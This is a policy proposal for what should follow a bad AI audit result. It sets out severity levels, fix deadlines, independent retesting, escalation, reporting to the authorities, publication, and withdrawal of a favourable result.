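Before an AI audit starts, whoever commissions it should agree with the developer on what will happen after a bad result. The levels and deadlines below are untested suggestions, and a commissioner may have good reasons to change them.

| Level | What it means | When the board committee hears | Deadline for the fix | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
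| Critical | The fault could lead to many deaths or a loss of control over the model, and no other safeguard would reliably prevent it | The same day | Before release or further use | The company holds the release and suspends the dangerous use, including by its own staff |
| Serious | An important safeguard is missing or doesn't work, but another still gives real protection | Within three days | 30 days | The release goes ahead only if the committee approves it and records its reasons |
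| Minor | A lapse that would not by itself put anyone in danger | In the final report | 90 days | None |

1. **Setting the level.** The auditor decides how severe a finding is. The company can add its objections but can't change the level or the auditor's wording.
2. **Retesting.** The company's statement that it has fixed a fault is not enough to close it. The auditor tests the fix with new tests that the developer has not seen, and checks whether it has caused a fault elsewhere.
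3. **Escalation.** A finding moves up one level if the company misses the deadline, or if the same fault comes back a third time within a year. Every three months, someone also reads all the minor findings together. At Boar's Head, a rule like this would have brought the recurring faults to senior officials long before the 69th record.
4. **Disagreement.** If the company disputes a critical finding, a second evaluator it did not choose examines the evidence within two weeks. The hold stays in place meanwhile. Suppose a developer makes ten releases a year and its auditor wrongly raises a critical finding at one release in twenty. The company would then lose two weeks about once every two years, which is a tolerable price for stopping a dangerous model.
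5. **Warning the authorities.** The auditor reports a critical finding to the government's AI institute at the same time as to the board, as food auditors must report serious risks under the FDA's programme. The contract has to permit this, because the auditor would otherwise be breaking a promise of confidentiality.
6. **Publication.** The auditor publishes a summary within 30 days of finishing, including any finding that is still open. It can delay the details of a weakness that attackers could use until the company has fixed it, but not the fact that a critical finding exists.
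7. **Withdrawing the pass.** The auditor withdraws a favourable result if the company misses a critical deadline, refuses a retest, removes a safeguard that the result relied on, or turns out to have misled the auditor. The company gets it back only after a new audit of everything the withdrawal affects.

A withdrawal achieves little if customers keep relying on an old copy of the report. The auditor should keep a public page showing whether each result still holds, and write to everyone known to have received the report. Government departments, insurers and large customers could agree in their contracts to stop using or insuring a model once its auditor has withdrawn the pass. Without such agreements, a developer could ignore the withdrawal.
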